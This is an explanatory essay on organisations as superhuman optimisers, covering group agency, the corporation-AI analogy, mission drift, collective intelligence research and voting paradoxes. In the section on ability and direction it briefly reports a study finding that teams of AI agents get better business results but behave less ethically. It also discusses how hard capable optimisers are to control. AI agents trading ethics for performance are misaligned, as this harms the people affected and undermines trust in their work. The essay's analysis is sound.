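# Organisations as superhuman optimisers, and the structures that keep them to their mission

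## What it means to call an organisation an optimiser

An organisation is a group of people who divide work among set roles and coordinate it by rules, usually for some declared purpose. Examples include companies, government agencies, charities, universities, trade unions and churches. Writers on artificial intelligence, law and philosophy sometimes describe organisations as optimisers. An optimiser is a system whose actions reliably push the world towards some outcomes over others, and it need not have a mind. A thermostat is a weak optimiser of the temperature in one room, while a supermarket chain is a much stronger optimiser of the quantity of groceries it sells.

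Organisations can do things that none of their members could do alone. A hospital can transplant a heart, which takes surgeons, nurses, anaesthetists, a blood bank and someone to maintain the generator. It can also slide into ordering scans because they bring in fees, though fees appear nowhere in its founding documents and perhaps no doctor there would defend the practice. Calling the hospital an optimiser means asking which outcomes it actually pushes towards, which may or may not be the ones its founders intended.

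### How a group can have a goal

People say that a bank wants to expand or that a ministry refuses to budge, although only the people inside them have wants. The usual explanation is that an organisation's procedures account for its behaviour better than any one person's wishes do. In a charity that funds rural clinics, for example, a programme officer scores applications against written criteria, a committee votes on the best of them, and a treasurer checks the total against the budget. All of these people may leave over ten years, and the charity will probably go on funding much the same sort of clinic, because their successors inherit the criteria, the committee and the budget.

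The best-known version of the idea that an organisation can be an agent comes from the philosopher Peter French. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) summarises his argument. A corporation has an internal decision structure, made up of an organisational flow chart and a set of rules for making corporate decisions. This structure subordinates some individuals' intentions and acts to those of others and combines them into one corporate decision. French concluded that the corporation is itself an agent and more than the sum of its members. A crowd at a bus stop has no such structure, so on French's account only the individual people in it make decisions.

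Much of the thinking behind an organisation's actions happens long before anyone acts. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide, gives the example of a thief who takes chewing gum from Target, the American retail chain. One employee responds, about as fast as any person would. Target contributed months or years earlier, by setting up the procedures and incentives that put an employee there ready to act. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) likens such routines to genes, because they store a firm's working knowledge and change under selection pressure. The likeness is loose, since routines operate inside structures that people designed.

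An organisation needs more than this to be an agent in a demanding sense. Christian List, who developed a theory of group agency with Philip Pettit, sets three conditions. An agent has representational states, which encode how things are; motivational states, which encode how it would like things to be; and the ability to act on its surroundings on the basis of both. *Beyond Personhood* (2024) applies the test to a robot arm. The model's weights and the current camera image represent the world, an instruction such as "move the bowl to the sink" serves as the motivational state, and the arm carries out the action. A central bank also fits rather well. Its inflation statistics represent how things are, its inflation target serves as the motivational state, and it acts by controlling an interest rate.

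List thinks that suitably organised firms, courts and states literally have goals, because social scientists represent them as goal-directed and could not otherwise make sense of what they do. Economists, for example, model the firm as a rational agent that maximises profit, as *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) points out. The philosopher Manuel Velasquez makes the strongest sustained objection. He argues that actions always originate in members, and that the corporation only carries out and shapes their intentions. He later added that a person's intentions literally reside in a conscious mind, whereas a group has only "as if" intentions, attributed to it by analogy or for legal convenience. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) describes a similar dispute in law, between theories on which the corporation is a fiction that the state creates and realist theories on which it comes to have interests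 of its own.

List's argument seems weaker than he needs it to be. Economists find the profit-maximising firm a useful simplification, but that does not show that real firms pursue one consistent goal. Still, whether a corporation counts as an optimiser does not depend on whether List or Velasquez is right. Velasquez grants that the corporation shapes its members' intentions. If it shapes them in the same direction year after year, even as staff change, then it reliably pushes the world towards some outcomes and so meets the definition of an optimiser.

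### The comparison with artificial intelligence

Several people independently noticed the resemblance between organisations and artificial agents. *Marx’s Theory of Alien Nation* (Frase, 2010) discusses an early version by the science-fiction writer Charles Stross, who called corporations "non-human entities with non-human goals" that can co-opt chief executives and politicians by rewarding them financially. Stross was trying to explain why voters feel powerless, and his image of humanity living in the aftermath of an alien invasion is vivid but not much of a theory of agency.

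In *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers (2012) argued that a corporation fits the definition of an agent in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook, which is anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. Some of a corporation's knowledge is in databases, reports and memos, but most is in the minds and skills of its members, including their sense of how people do things there. It draws inferences through business processes, or when one person proposes a decision and colleagues check it against the organisation's goals before anybody acts. Kuipers put for-profit companies in the same genus as non-profits, unions, governments and churches.

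Even a thermostat passes the textbook's test. Kuipers's better evidence is that Apple forced out its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985. He reasoned that this could not have happened if the company and the man had been the same agent. He conceded that the episode can also be seen as office politics among senior managers, but replied that such politics is how a corporate entity decides, much as competing signals among neurons determine which of them fires. The case does establish that Apple was not simply an extension of Jobs. It cannot settle whether Apple had a goal of its own or whether other managers with their own goals happened to prevail that year. Kuipers allowed for degrees of agency, and thought the agency of a tiny company indistinguishable from that of its creators.

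He also listed ways in which corporations differ from human beings. A corporation probably has no consciousness, so it cannot feel shame or guilt, and in that sense it has no conscience. It lacks imagination and depends on people such as Jobs to supply it. It has no fixed lifespan, and it can split, merge or own other corporations. Because corporations compete, those that survive tend to be those that accumulate and protect wealth, whether or not anyone designed them with a drive to survive.

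Stross returned to the theme in his December 2017 talk *Dude, you broke the Future!*, describing corporations as "very old, very slow" artificial intelligences. He quoted the jurist Stewart Kyd's eighteenth-century definition of a corporation as a collection of individuals "united into one body" with "perpetual succession", and asked his audience of programmers whether it sounded like a piece of software. He said that staff are as replaceable as the cells of a body, and that a board can remove a chief executive who damages the firm.

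Stross's most useful contribution was to distinguish a company's overt goal from its implicit one. The overt goal might be making electric cars, brewing beer or selling life insurance. The implicit goal, which all companies share, is revenue, because a company without it goes bust or gets taken over by a competitor. Stross compared this to the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only aim is to make more paperclips and which turns everything within reach into them. Companies mostly earn revenue by pursuing their overt goal. Sometimes they instead try to change their surroundings so that revenue comes in regardless, as when car makers lobby for laws that favour cars over trams.

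One of Stross's own figures is hard to reconcile with his picture of companies as relentless machines. A typical company in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, had a lifespan of 60 years in the 1950s and under 20 by the time he spoke. He attributed the change largely to companies absorbing one another. That may be right, but it means that most of these companies, supposedly built to survive, are not very good at it. Competition can fill the world with revenue-seeking firms even if each is a mediocre optimiser.

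By then the comparison was being used in arguments about AI itself. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang claimed that Silicon Valley's billionaires, in fearing a runaway AI, were projecting the habits of their own companies onto computers. Scott Alexander's reply on his blog Slate Star Codex, *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), accepted the likeness but rejected the inference. Fusion power plants would resemble stars in many ways, but that is no reason to think they will never exist. Alexander classed corporations and future AI systems together as "non-human optimizers", though he warned against pushing the comparison too far. His example was Facebook, where everyone knew that users value meaningful offline friendships but the company had no incentive to act on that knowledge. An organisation can therefore work against people's interests even when its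 members know everything needed to serve those people well.

Philosophers and lawyers now take the parallel between organisations and AI seriously. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that both are non-human, goal-directed agents and raise similar problems of morality and regulation. *From Slaves to Synths?* identifies the main difference as the fact that corporations are made up of humans, so their decisions can ultimately be traced back to people. This is a considerable advantage for anyone trying to keep an organisation honest.

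### Three forms of superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) offers a more careful way to classify organisations by distinguishing three forms that an intellect far beyond a human's might take.

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects. In the definition that the EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* takes from Bostrom, its performance across many very general domains "vastly outstrips" that of any current cognitive system.
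- A quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, without necessarily being faster at the things humans can do.

According to AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles on AI risk, corporations come closest to collective superintelligence, but they fall short because Bostrom reserved the term for systems much more powerful than any present human group. Corporations do have a strong collective intelligence for work that divides into many human-sized pieces, such as designing every part of a smartphone or selling coffee in thousands of places at once. They are superhuman at those tasks if the word means only "better than any single human at the task in question", but not at tasks that depend on speed or on one exceptional mind.

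In Bostrom's scheme, a collective can improve either by adding intellects or by organising its existing ones better. An organisation's structure is therefore one source of its ability, as well as a possible means of steering it.

### Missions, and how organisations leave them

A mission-driven organisation has founding documents that commit it to a purpose other than the gain of its owners or staff. Most charities and public agencies are mission-driven, and so are some companies with unusual charters. Mission drift is a lasting change in what such an organisation pursues, away from its stated purpose. A housing charity that builds too few homes in a bad year has not drifted, but it probably has if it spends a decade picking whichever projects photograph well for donors, even if every annual report repeats the original mission word for word.

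Economists and lawyers analyse much of this in terms of principals and agents. An agent does work on behalf of a principal and usually knows more about the work than the principal does. A surgeon, for example, is the agent of a patient. (This sense of "agent", meaning a hired hand or representative, has little to do with the agents of Kuipers and List.) The arrangement exposes the principal to what *Governing AI Agents* (2025) calls the "opportunism" of agents. An organisation contains a chain of such relations, from donors to board to director to staff.

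When a goal is hard to measure, principals often pay or judge agents on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for that goal. Revenue may stand in for public benefit, or exam results for education. The problem with proxies is known as Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Whether paying executives in stock options is a problem or a remedy depends on who the company's principal is, meaning whose interests it should serve. O'Reilly (2023), in *The Alignment Problem Is Not New*, takes the principal to be the public, and complains that options enrich executives and board members for pursuing share value when they ought to restrain that pursuit. A shareholder would call the same options a remedy, since they give managers a reason to serve the owners. The principal is even less clear in a mission-driven organisation, where the founders may be dead, the donors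 far away, and the people it exists to help usually have no power to dismiss anyone.

An organisation can drift from its mission without anyone being dishonest, so it helps to distinguish two kinds of corruption. In corruption of persons, an individual abuses a position for private gain. Stross's example is Ernest Marples, the British transport minister who oversaw railway cuts and a surge of road building in the 1960s and, in Stross's telling, made a considerable fortune from shares in motorway construction firms. Stross insinuates that the two were connected but does not prove it. Institutional corruption, a concept the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig did much to develop, is influence, often legal, that systematically weakens an institution's ability to serve its purpose. Corporate spending on American elections may be an example. The Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision of 2010 permits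 it, and nobody need take a bribe, but Kuipers worried that it lets corporations use enormous resources to sway voters whose interests differ from theirs. Prosecutors can charge a minister who abuses his office, but when the influence is legal, a remedy would have to change the rules.

### Ability and direction

Two claims need testing against evidence. The first is that organisations are more capable than their members in some respects. The second is that an organisation's structure can keep this ability directed at its mission. Structure here includes who holds legal control, who inspects the work, how long leaders stay and what outsiders can see. Smartphones and heart transplants make the first claim easy to accept in outline, though its extent is less clear. The second claim is much less secure.

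An organisation's ability and its goal belong together because a wrong goal does more harm when a more capable organisation pursues it. A private tutor who starts teaching only to the test does a disservice to a dozen pupils, while a national examination board that rewards the same habit can narrow the schooling of a whole country. Greater ability need not make drift more likely, and a large organisation can afford auditors that a small one cannot. But *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) reports better business results alongside worse ethics in teams of AI agents.

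A capable organisation can also use its abilities to weaken the constraints on it. O'Reilly recalls that Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid OxyContin, successfully lobbied regulators to limit the risk warnings they had planned for doctors. A lone physician with a dangerous remedy could not have done that. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, observes that by recognising corporations, the law created entities powerful enough to shape it to their own ends. He describes the law's record in dealing with corporations and governments as "mixed", and says that this is putting it diplomatically. Safeguards that would restrain an ordinary person may not restrain an organisation that has a legal department and can wait a century.

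Kuipers thought that the checks and balances inside a large corporation are fairly good at stopping even a founder or chief executive from changing its priorities. If so, they protect whatever priorities the corporation has at the time, which makes this problem harder to solve by design. Once the mission has slipped, rules that would have protected it from a bad leader will also stop a good leader from restoring it.

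## How organisations outperform their members, and where they do not

Organisations gain ability by combining people, and each way of combining them suits some kinds of work better than others. For example, splitting a job among fifty people helps a great deal with a census but hardly at all with choosing a chess move.

### Parallel work and specialisation

In parallel work, people do separate pieces of a job at the same time. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, gives the example of adding up a thousand numbers. Ten people can take a hundred numbers each, and one of them then adds the ten subtotals. The method suits any task whose pieces do not depend on one another, such as counting votes or inspecting restaurants. It fails for a simulation in which each second's result depends on the one before, because nobody can start on the hundredth second until the ninety-ninth is finished.

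Miles borrows two terms from computer networking to describe what an organisation gains. Throughput is the amount of work a system completes in a given time, and latency is how long a single item takes to pass through it. A disk sent by post has high throughput because it holds a vast amount of data, but it also has high latency because the data takes days to arrive. Companies also have high throughput and high latency. A tax office can process a million returns in a season, but a taxpayer with one odd question may wait weeks for an answer.

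Specialisation helps when the parts of a task require different skills. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article on a website that explained ideas in mathematics and AI safety, gives the example of Boeing, which could probably design a far better passenger aircraft than any one of its engineers could alone. Miles makes the same point about SpaceX, where one person may know engines, another aerodynamics and another avionics. He thinks this makes the company's intelligence superhumanly broad but not superhumanly high, since no part of the rocket is better than its specialist can make it. Breadth can still be decisive, because an airliner with superb wings is useless if its engines are amateurish.

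Deadlines add to the advantage. In a LessWrong discussion of blogospheroid's *Imperfect Levers* (2010), one commenter described a robotics team that had six weeks and a fixed budget to build a robot. He wrote that even when the team made a mess of things, it did better than he or anyone else on it could have done alone. Another commenter observed that people can specialise only because they belong to organisations. This makes the comparison with a lone individual slightly unfair. A Boeing engineer who has spent twenty years on wing flaps is poor at designing whole aircraft partly because Boeing paid other people to work on the engines.

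### Choosing the best member or the best idea

An organisation can also give a task to its best member, or collect many suggestions and keep the best one. This suits work where one excellent contribution is worth more than a hundred good ones, such as proving a theorem. It requires someone who can tell which contribution is best.

Size helps less than one might expect. Suppose that ability at some task follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), and that an organisation picks the most able person from a random sample. The table below gives the average ability of the person it picks, in standard deviations above the population mean and as a score on a scale with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20.

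| People to choose from | Standard deviations above the mean | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 131 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 150 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 165 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 197 |

The best of a million people is, on average, less than two standard deviations better than the best of a thousand. The tail of a bell curve thins so fast that the expected best grows only roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of people. The best of seven billion would on average be about 6.4 standard deviations above the mean.

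Miles simulated the same model for the quality of ideas, on the scale in the table's last column. He reported averages of about 107 for two people, 125 for a hundred and 135 for a thousand. These figures are too low for the distribution he described, which gives 111, 150 and 165, but both sets show diminishing returns. He also thought the model was too favourable to companies. It assumes that colleagues' suggestions are independent, although people with similar training tend to have similar ideas, and that somebody recognises the best suggestion.

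His example of the second problem is from the 2016 match between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo's thirty-seventh move looked like a mistake to a commentator, but it more or less won the game. Miles argues that if an employee had suggested the move in a company that played Go, the people in charge would almost certainly have rejected it. The judgement of decision-makers therefore limits which ideas a company can use. Cheap tests loosen this limit a little. A shop can put an odd product on the shelf for a week without any manager understanding why it might sell. A rocket company, however, may learn that a design is bad only when the rocket explodes.

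This result also depends on the bell curve. The commercial value of inventions is probably far more uneven, with a few worth thousands of times as much as the typical one. If the chance that an invention is worth more than x falls in proportion to 1/x², the expected value of the best of n inventions grows with the square root of n. A thousand times as many inventions would then make the best one about 32 times as valuable. A drug company may therefore gain much more from size than a chess club does.

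### Pooling judgements

Members can also combine their judgements, by voting or by averaging their estimates. The classic result here is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns a question with two possible answers, one of which is right. An odd number n of people vote, and each is right with probability p. Their votes are independent, so one person's mistake makes nobody else's more likely. The probability that the majority is right is

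P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to k = n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of n. If p is above one half, P rises towards certainty as the number of voters grows.

If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority vote among three is right about 65% of the time, among eleven about 75%, and among 101 about 98%. With 101 voters, about 61 vote correctly on average, and the majority is wrong only if 50 or fewer do, which is rare.

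Copying destroys most of this gain. If all 101 copy one voter, they are right only as often as that voter, 60% of the time. Even if only twenty people copy one colleague and the other eighty vote independently, the majority is right only about 71% of the time. Voting also magnifies a shared tendency to be wrong. When each person is right 40% of the time, a majority of 101 independent voters is right about 2% of the time.

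Pooling therefore suits questions that have a right answer and on which people hold separate evidence, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. *AI-enhanced collective intelligence* distinguishes this "wisdom of crowds", which comes from combining independent judgements, from the intelligence of groups whose members interact. Most organisations rely on the second kind. Colleagues read the same reports and usually know what the boss thinks, so their judgements lose some of the independence that Condorcet assumed. But discussion lets the one person who knows the answer persuade the others, which a simple vote does not. A bank could get some of both benefits by asking its loan officers to write down their verdicts before they meet.

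Some firms do use their staff in this way. One LessWrong commenter wrote that several retailers poll their employees, who resemble their customers, about which products to stock. A firm could also run an internal prediction market, where employees bet on, for example, whether a product will ship on time. According to Arbital, extremely few companies have tried this, perhaps because the forecasts often embarrass overconfident managers. That explanation seems plausible, but it is a guess.

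### Memory that outlasts careers

An organisation can work on something for longer than any one person's career. A forestry service plants oaks that its present staff will never fell, and an insurer can set prices from a century of claims. An organisation's memory helps with slow projects and with rare events, such as great floods, that one person might see once or never. Staff keep this memory in files, manuals, the training they give newcomers, and the routines that *From Firms to Computation* likened to genes.

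Organisations are often bad at retaining knowledge. A member of one robotics team thought the team largely could not remember anything that its individual members did not. A ministry with an archive does better, but only if some official knows that the relevant file exists. Records also tend to preserve decisions better than the reasons for them. An engineer who finds a safety rule from 1970 may not know what accident it was meant to prevent, and so cannot tell whether it is still needed.

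### What coordination costs

Using any of these advantages takes time and attention, and takes more of both as an organisation grows. Five colleagues form ten possible pairs, fifty form 1,225 and five hundred form 124,750. Organisations appoint managers so that most of these pairs don't need to talk directly, but information then has to travel through the managers. If a warning goes through five managers and each passes on 80% of the important details they receive, about a third of the important details reach the top.

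A simple model shows how growth can make an organisation slower. Suppose a project contains 1,000 hours of steps that must be done in order and 9,000 hours of work that can be divided freely among people, and that each person adds one hour of meetings, which everyone attends. With n people, the project takes 1,000 + 9,000/n + n hours. Ten people finish in 1,910 hours, a hundred in 1,190, and a thousand in 2,009, so a thousand people are slower than ten. The project finishes fastest with about 95 people, and it can never take less than 1,000 hours because the ordered steps alone take that long. The figures are invented, but most real projects contain some steps that must be done in order, and adding people always creates some coordination work.

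Some work can hardly be divided among people. A LessWrong commenter could think of only one great work of literature written by a committee, the King James Bible. Another replied that hermits have not written many either, because good writers usually belong to loose circles of people who inspire one another. The robotics builder similarly doubted that merging all the world's universities into one would produce scientific breakthroughs much faster, though he expected it to speed up small improvements a good deal.

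A third commenter, Nornagest, distinguished an organisation's raw thinking power from its skill in allocating it. Any large organisation has more thinking power than any individual, but it can waste much of it through groupthink, in which members suppress their doubts to keep the peace, or through the Peter principle, by which people rise through the ranks until they reach a job they do badly. Nornagest still suspected that organisations outperform individuals most of the time, "with some substantial caveats".

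### Experiments on small groups

Psychologists have tried to measure directly how able a group is. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and a single statistical factor, called g or general intelligence, typically accounts for 30 to 50% of the variation in individuals' scores. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) looked for a similar factor, which they called c, in 699 people divided into 192 groups of two to five.

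In the first study, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiations, and then played draughts against a computer. One factor accounted for 43% of the variation in the groups' scores, and the next for only 18%. A group's c score correlated with its result at draughts at 0.52. The correlation was 0.18 for the members' average intelligence and 0.13 for the cleverest member's, and neither was statistically significant. The second study had 152 groups and again found a dominant factor, which accounted for 44% of the variation. Its final task was architectural design, and the correlation between c and the result was weaker, at 0.28.

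The researchers found that c was higher in groups whose members were good at reading emotions from pictures of people's eyes (a correlation of 0.26) and lower in groups where a few people did most of the talking (−0.41). Groups with more women also did better, largely because the women scored higher on the eyes test. However, *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* notes that people without neurological differences often score near the test's maximum, so it may be bad at telling them apart.

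Other researchers had much less success finding c. *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) collected 19 samples, seven of them from teams independent of Woolley and her co-authors. Woolley's circle reproduced the factor every time, while the independent teams all failed at least in part. One of those teams, Barlow and Dennis, tested 86 online groups and found that only half of the correlations between tasks were positive. Barlow concluded in *Collective intelligence is not necessarily present in virtual groups* that performance depends more on the task and on how members communicate than on how intelligent they are. But *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines*, from Woolley's side of the dispute, reports a dominant factor in online groups too, which accounted for 41% of the variation, compared with 49% in face-to-face groups.

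Researchers also dispute whether c is anything more than the intelligence of the members. Bates and Gupta, in studies that Rowe and colleagues reviewed, found that average individual IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups. Credé and Howardson reanalysed six samples and concluded that the data did not support a general factor, and Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) replied in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*. When Rowe and colleagues pooled the results of 857 groups, c correlated at 0.26 with performance on a separate task (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.40). In a smaller pool of 366 groups, average IQ correlated at only 0.06. However, nearly all the studies behind the figure for c came from Woolley and her colleagues, and about 80% of the studies were too small to detect such correlations reliably. Three earlier meta-analyses had also put the correlation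 between average IQ and group performance much higher, at 0.28.

The largest analysis, *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), combined 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and found strong support for a general factor, c. The way members worked together predicted c best, followed by individual skill and then group composition. *High-performing teams* (Rowe, Hattie and Munro, 2024) reports the analysis's main figures as an average correlation of 0.27 between tasks and a factor that accounted for 44% of the variation. Rowe and colleagues object that Riedl's team, which includes Woolley, used only its own studies and left out most of the unfavourable ones. In their own experiment with 85 students, two factors fitted the data better than one, but the 29 groups are a small sample for this question. Kommol, Riedl and Woolley have since reanalysed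 data on the same number of people and groups as in 2021, and in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (2025) they now favour a hierarchy with three components, collective memory, attention and reasoning.

It seems likely that some groups are better than others across a fair range of tasks, partly because of how their members work together. The effect is probably modest, since a correlation of 0.26 accounts for about 7% of the variation in performance. All of these studies compare groups with other groups, so a high c score does not mean that a group beat its best member. The groups were also just a handful of people meeting for an afternoon, with no departments, archives or budget, so the results apply better to committees than to large companies such as Boeing.

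### Corporations and superintelligence

Some writers go further and call corporations superintelligences. Arbital's article on corporations tests the comparison by listing properties that an advanced AI might have and considering which of them companies fully share. It accepts that companies are strongly superhuman at work that many people can do in parallel, but says that on other tasks they range from below human level to the level of a very good human. Its example is a company the size of Microsoft trying to play Go in 2010, before computers could beat the champions. The company could find its strongest player, but would not play much better than that person, and so would lose to the world champion.

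The article's other example is a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played over the internet against the public, who voted on each reply, and won. Miles uses the game too, and adds that a team of reasonably good players who share control of one side in a strategy game will lose to a single very good player. The chess game is weaker evidence against groups, because the crowd lasted 62 moves and most of its members would have lost much sooner alone. But strong players advised the crowd, so its good play may not have come from the voting.

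The important question is whether running a company is more like designing aircraft or playing Go. According to Arbital, strategy is more like Go, and companies usually plan less well than their smartest employee and often less well than their own chief executive. Miles agrees that when a company outwits its rivals, it is usually because of a few unusually clever people at the top. Neither offers systematic evidence. *Imperfect Levers* similarly argued that one person with all of a company's useful knowledge would make better decisions than most companies do. Critics replied that nobody could hold that much knowledge, which is why companies are needed.

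Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* makes the argument more precise. An agent is epistemically efficient, relative to some observer, if the observer cannot predict the direction of its errors. It is instrumentally efficient if the observer can never think of a better way to achieve the agent's goals. Short-term prices of heavily traded shares come close to the first standard, and a modern chess program meets the second relative to an ordinary player. Companies meet neither standard. A company's share price often jumps when it dismisses its chief executive or drops a policy that investors had known for years to be a mistake. The mistake persisted because the investors had no way to profit from correcting it.

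Size also gives companies no advantage in thinking speed, because their members think at human speed, as do the rivals, governments and critics around them. Arbital's article on corporations contrasts companies with a hypothetical AI that could think much faster than people, improve its own workings and run perfectly cooperative copies of itself. Miles thinks slowness is a large part of why companies can be controlled, since even governments can sometimes move fast enough to deal with them. Teams of AI agents may not share this limit.

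In a comment on the article on efficiency, a reader objected that very little depends on being "smarter in every way". The reader argued that most arguments about dangerous AI concern systems that are smarter than people in some ways, and that keeping such a system to its purpose remains the same kind of problem when it becomes better at everything. The reader also thought that an idealised corporation is a better starting point for imagining AI than an idealised human, and that solutions for controlling one might also work for the other. The reply was that efficiency helps distinguish the most important superintelligences from much weaker things, such as corporations, that people are tempted to worry about equally.

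Arbital and the reader are mostly answering different questions. Arbital gives good reasons to think a company is far less dangerous than a machine that outthinks everyone, and the reader is right that a company can still be hard to control. A bank with ten thousand employees can resist its regulator without a plan too clever for the regulator to understand. It can produce more contracts in a month than ten inspectors could read in a year, and if the inspectors take it to court, it can prolong the case with appeals until after they have retired.

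## How far an organisation pursues a single goal

Coherence is how well an entity's behaviour fits the pursuit of one consistent set of goals. A bank that can outlast its regulator is most dangerous when its staff all work towards the same goal. If one department lobbies against a rule while another spends millions complying with it, much of the bank's ability cancels out. Organisations may be less coherent than the word "optimiser" suggests, partly because a group can contradict itself even when each member is perfectly consistent.

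### When majority votes contradict each other

Suppose a charity owns a hospital. Its rules allow a sale if and only if the price is fair and the buyer will keep treating patients who cannot pay. Three trustees vote on each condition, and then on whether the rules allow the sale.

| Trustee | Is the price fair? | Will the buyer treat poor patients? | Do the rules allow the sale? |
|---|---|---|---|
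| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

All three trustees reason correctly from what they believe, but the board as a whole has accepted both conditions and rejected the conclusion that follows from them.

Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. According to *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014), it generalises the "doctrinal paradox", which Kornhauser and Sager noticed in court cases in 1986, though versions of the puzzle go back to 1922. In the legal version, three judges vote on whether there was a valid contract, whether the defendant broke it and whether she is therefore liable.

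How often this happens depends on how the trustees' opinions are spread. A trustee can accept both conditions, only the first, only the second, or neither. If each trustee picks one of these four positions at random, a board of three contradicts itself in 6 of the 64 combinations, or about 9% of the time. The figure approaches 25% as the board grows. Real trustees' opinions aren't random, and a board whose members mostly agree should have the problem less often. But real boards tend to spread such votes over several meetings, which makes a contradiction harder to notice.

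List and Pettit, in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002), proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. Their theorem covers any procedure that accepts every combination of opinions in which each member's own are consistent, gives all members equal weight, and settles every proposition by the same method, based only on members' opinions of that proposition. When the propositions are connected as they are in the hospital case, no such procedure can guarantee a complete and consistent set of group judgements.

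The same difficulty arises when a group combines numerical estimates. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) gives the example of three experts who each estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its GDP, which is the product of the two. Each expert's own figures multiply correctly. The median estimates of €106,000 per worker and 26 million workers multiply to €2,756 billion, but the median estimate of GDP is €2,900 billion. Averaging also fails, since the average GDP estimate is about €3,016 billion while the other two averages multiply to €3,090 billion. A finance committee that adopts the median forecast for every line could produce a budget that does not add up.

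A group's priorities can conflict too. Suppose Ana ranks treatment first, then prevention, then research; Ben ranks prevention first, then research, then treatment; and Carla ranks research first, then treatment, then prevention. Two of the three prefer treatment to prevention, two prefer prevention to research, and two prefer research to treatment. The charity then has no top priority, and what it funds may depend on which pair the chair puts to a vote first. List and Pettit (2004) compared their theorem with older results about preferences of this kind.

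### Whether the group has a view of its own

A board can avoid the contradiction, but every way of doing so has a drawback. It could let the chair decide everything, but then the trustees' views would not have equal weight. It could require unanimity, but the trustees in the example agree on none of the three questions, so the board would have no position. It could vote only on the sale, but then it could not explain its decision by citing a condition it thinks the buyer fails.

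Dietrich and List discuss a fourth option, the premise-based procedure. The group votes only on the premises and derives the conclusion from them, so the result is always consistent. Here the board would sell the hospital, although two of its three trustees believe the rules forbid it. The method works best when it is clear which questions are the premises. This is clear from the charity's rules, but Dietrich and List warn that in a complex system such as an economy, there may be no clear division between premises and conclusions. The result then depends on which questions the group treats as premises.

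List and Pettit built their case for group agency on this result, most fully in their 2011 book *Group Agency*. To stay consistent, a group must sometimes take a position that most of its members reject. An outsider trying to predict whether the board will sell therefore needs to know its procedure and its earlier decisions, as well as what the trustees think of the sale. List and Pettit conclude that a group which manages its judgements in this way is an agent in its own right, with attitudes that are not just a summary of its members' attitudes.

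An individualist such as Velasquez, who holds that groups have only "as if" intentions, can accept the theorem and still reject this conclusion. Three people's opinions and a rule that people adopted fully determine the board's decision. On this view, saying that the board "believes" the sale is permissible is shorthand for the result of applying the rule. List and Pettit agree that a group's attitudes depend entirely on its members, so the disagreement is about whether the shorthand describes something real.

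The individualist can add that members don't always vote honestly. Suppose Ben cares more about stopping the sale than about answering truthfully. If he falsely votes that the price is unfair, the first condition fails by two votes to one and the hospital stays with the charity. One member's lie has then decided the outcome, so the board loses its supposed independence from its members. Dietrich and List prove that when three or more questions are connected, no procedure that meets a few basic conditions of fairness and consistency can rule out opportunities for this kind of manipulation. They add that members may not take these opportunities, because they may not know how others will vote or may care about being truthful.

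List and Pettit's argument shows that an organisation can hold to a position that most of its members reject, so good people may not be enough to keep it to its mission. But the argument doesn't show that most organisations are coherent. If anything, it gives a reason to expect that most aren't, because consistency requires a special procedure and someone to enforce it. An organisation that just votes on each matter as it comes up will probably contradict itself eventually.

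### A survey of intelligence and coherence

In 2023 the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein ran a small survey to see whether people judge more intelligent things to be more coherent. He doubted the common fear that a superintelligent AI would relentlessly pursue one wrong goal, but his survey also covered organisations. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up he co-wrote, restates the design. Four people listed a total of 60 AI models, non-human organisms, well-known humans and institutions. Five raters ranked them by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence, which the instructions explained partly as not being "a hot mess of self-undermining behavior". Sohl-Dickstein did not tell the raters his hypothesis.

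The smarter an organisation seemed to the first group, the less coherent it tended to seem to the second. The second group judged the US Congress to be one of the least coherent organisations. The same pattern appeared among living creatures and among AI models.

Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot experiment with suggestive results. His raters were few, knew him personally and had similar backgrounds in neuroscience or machine learning. They largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, so they may have understood coherence differently. He also noted that an intelligent entity might look incoherent only because observers cannot follow its plans.

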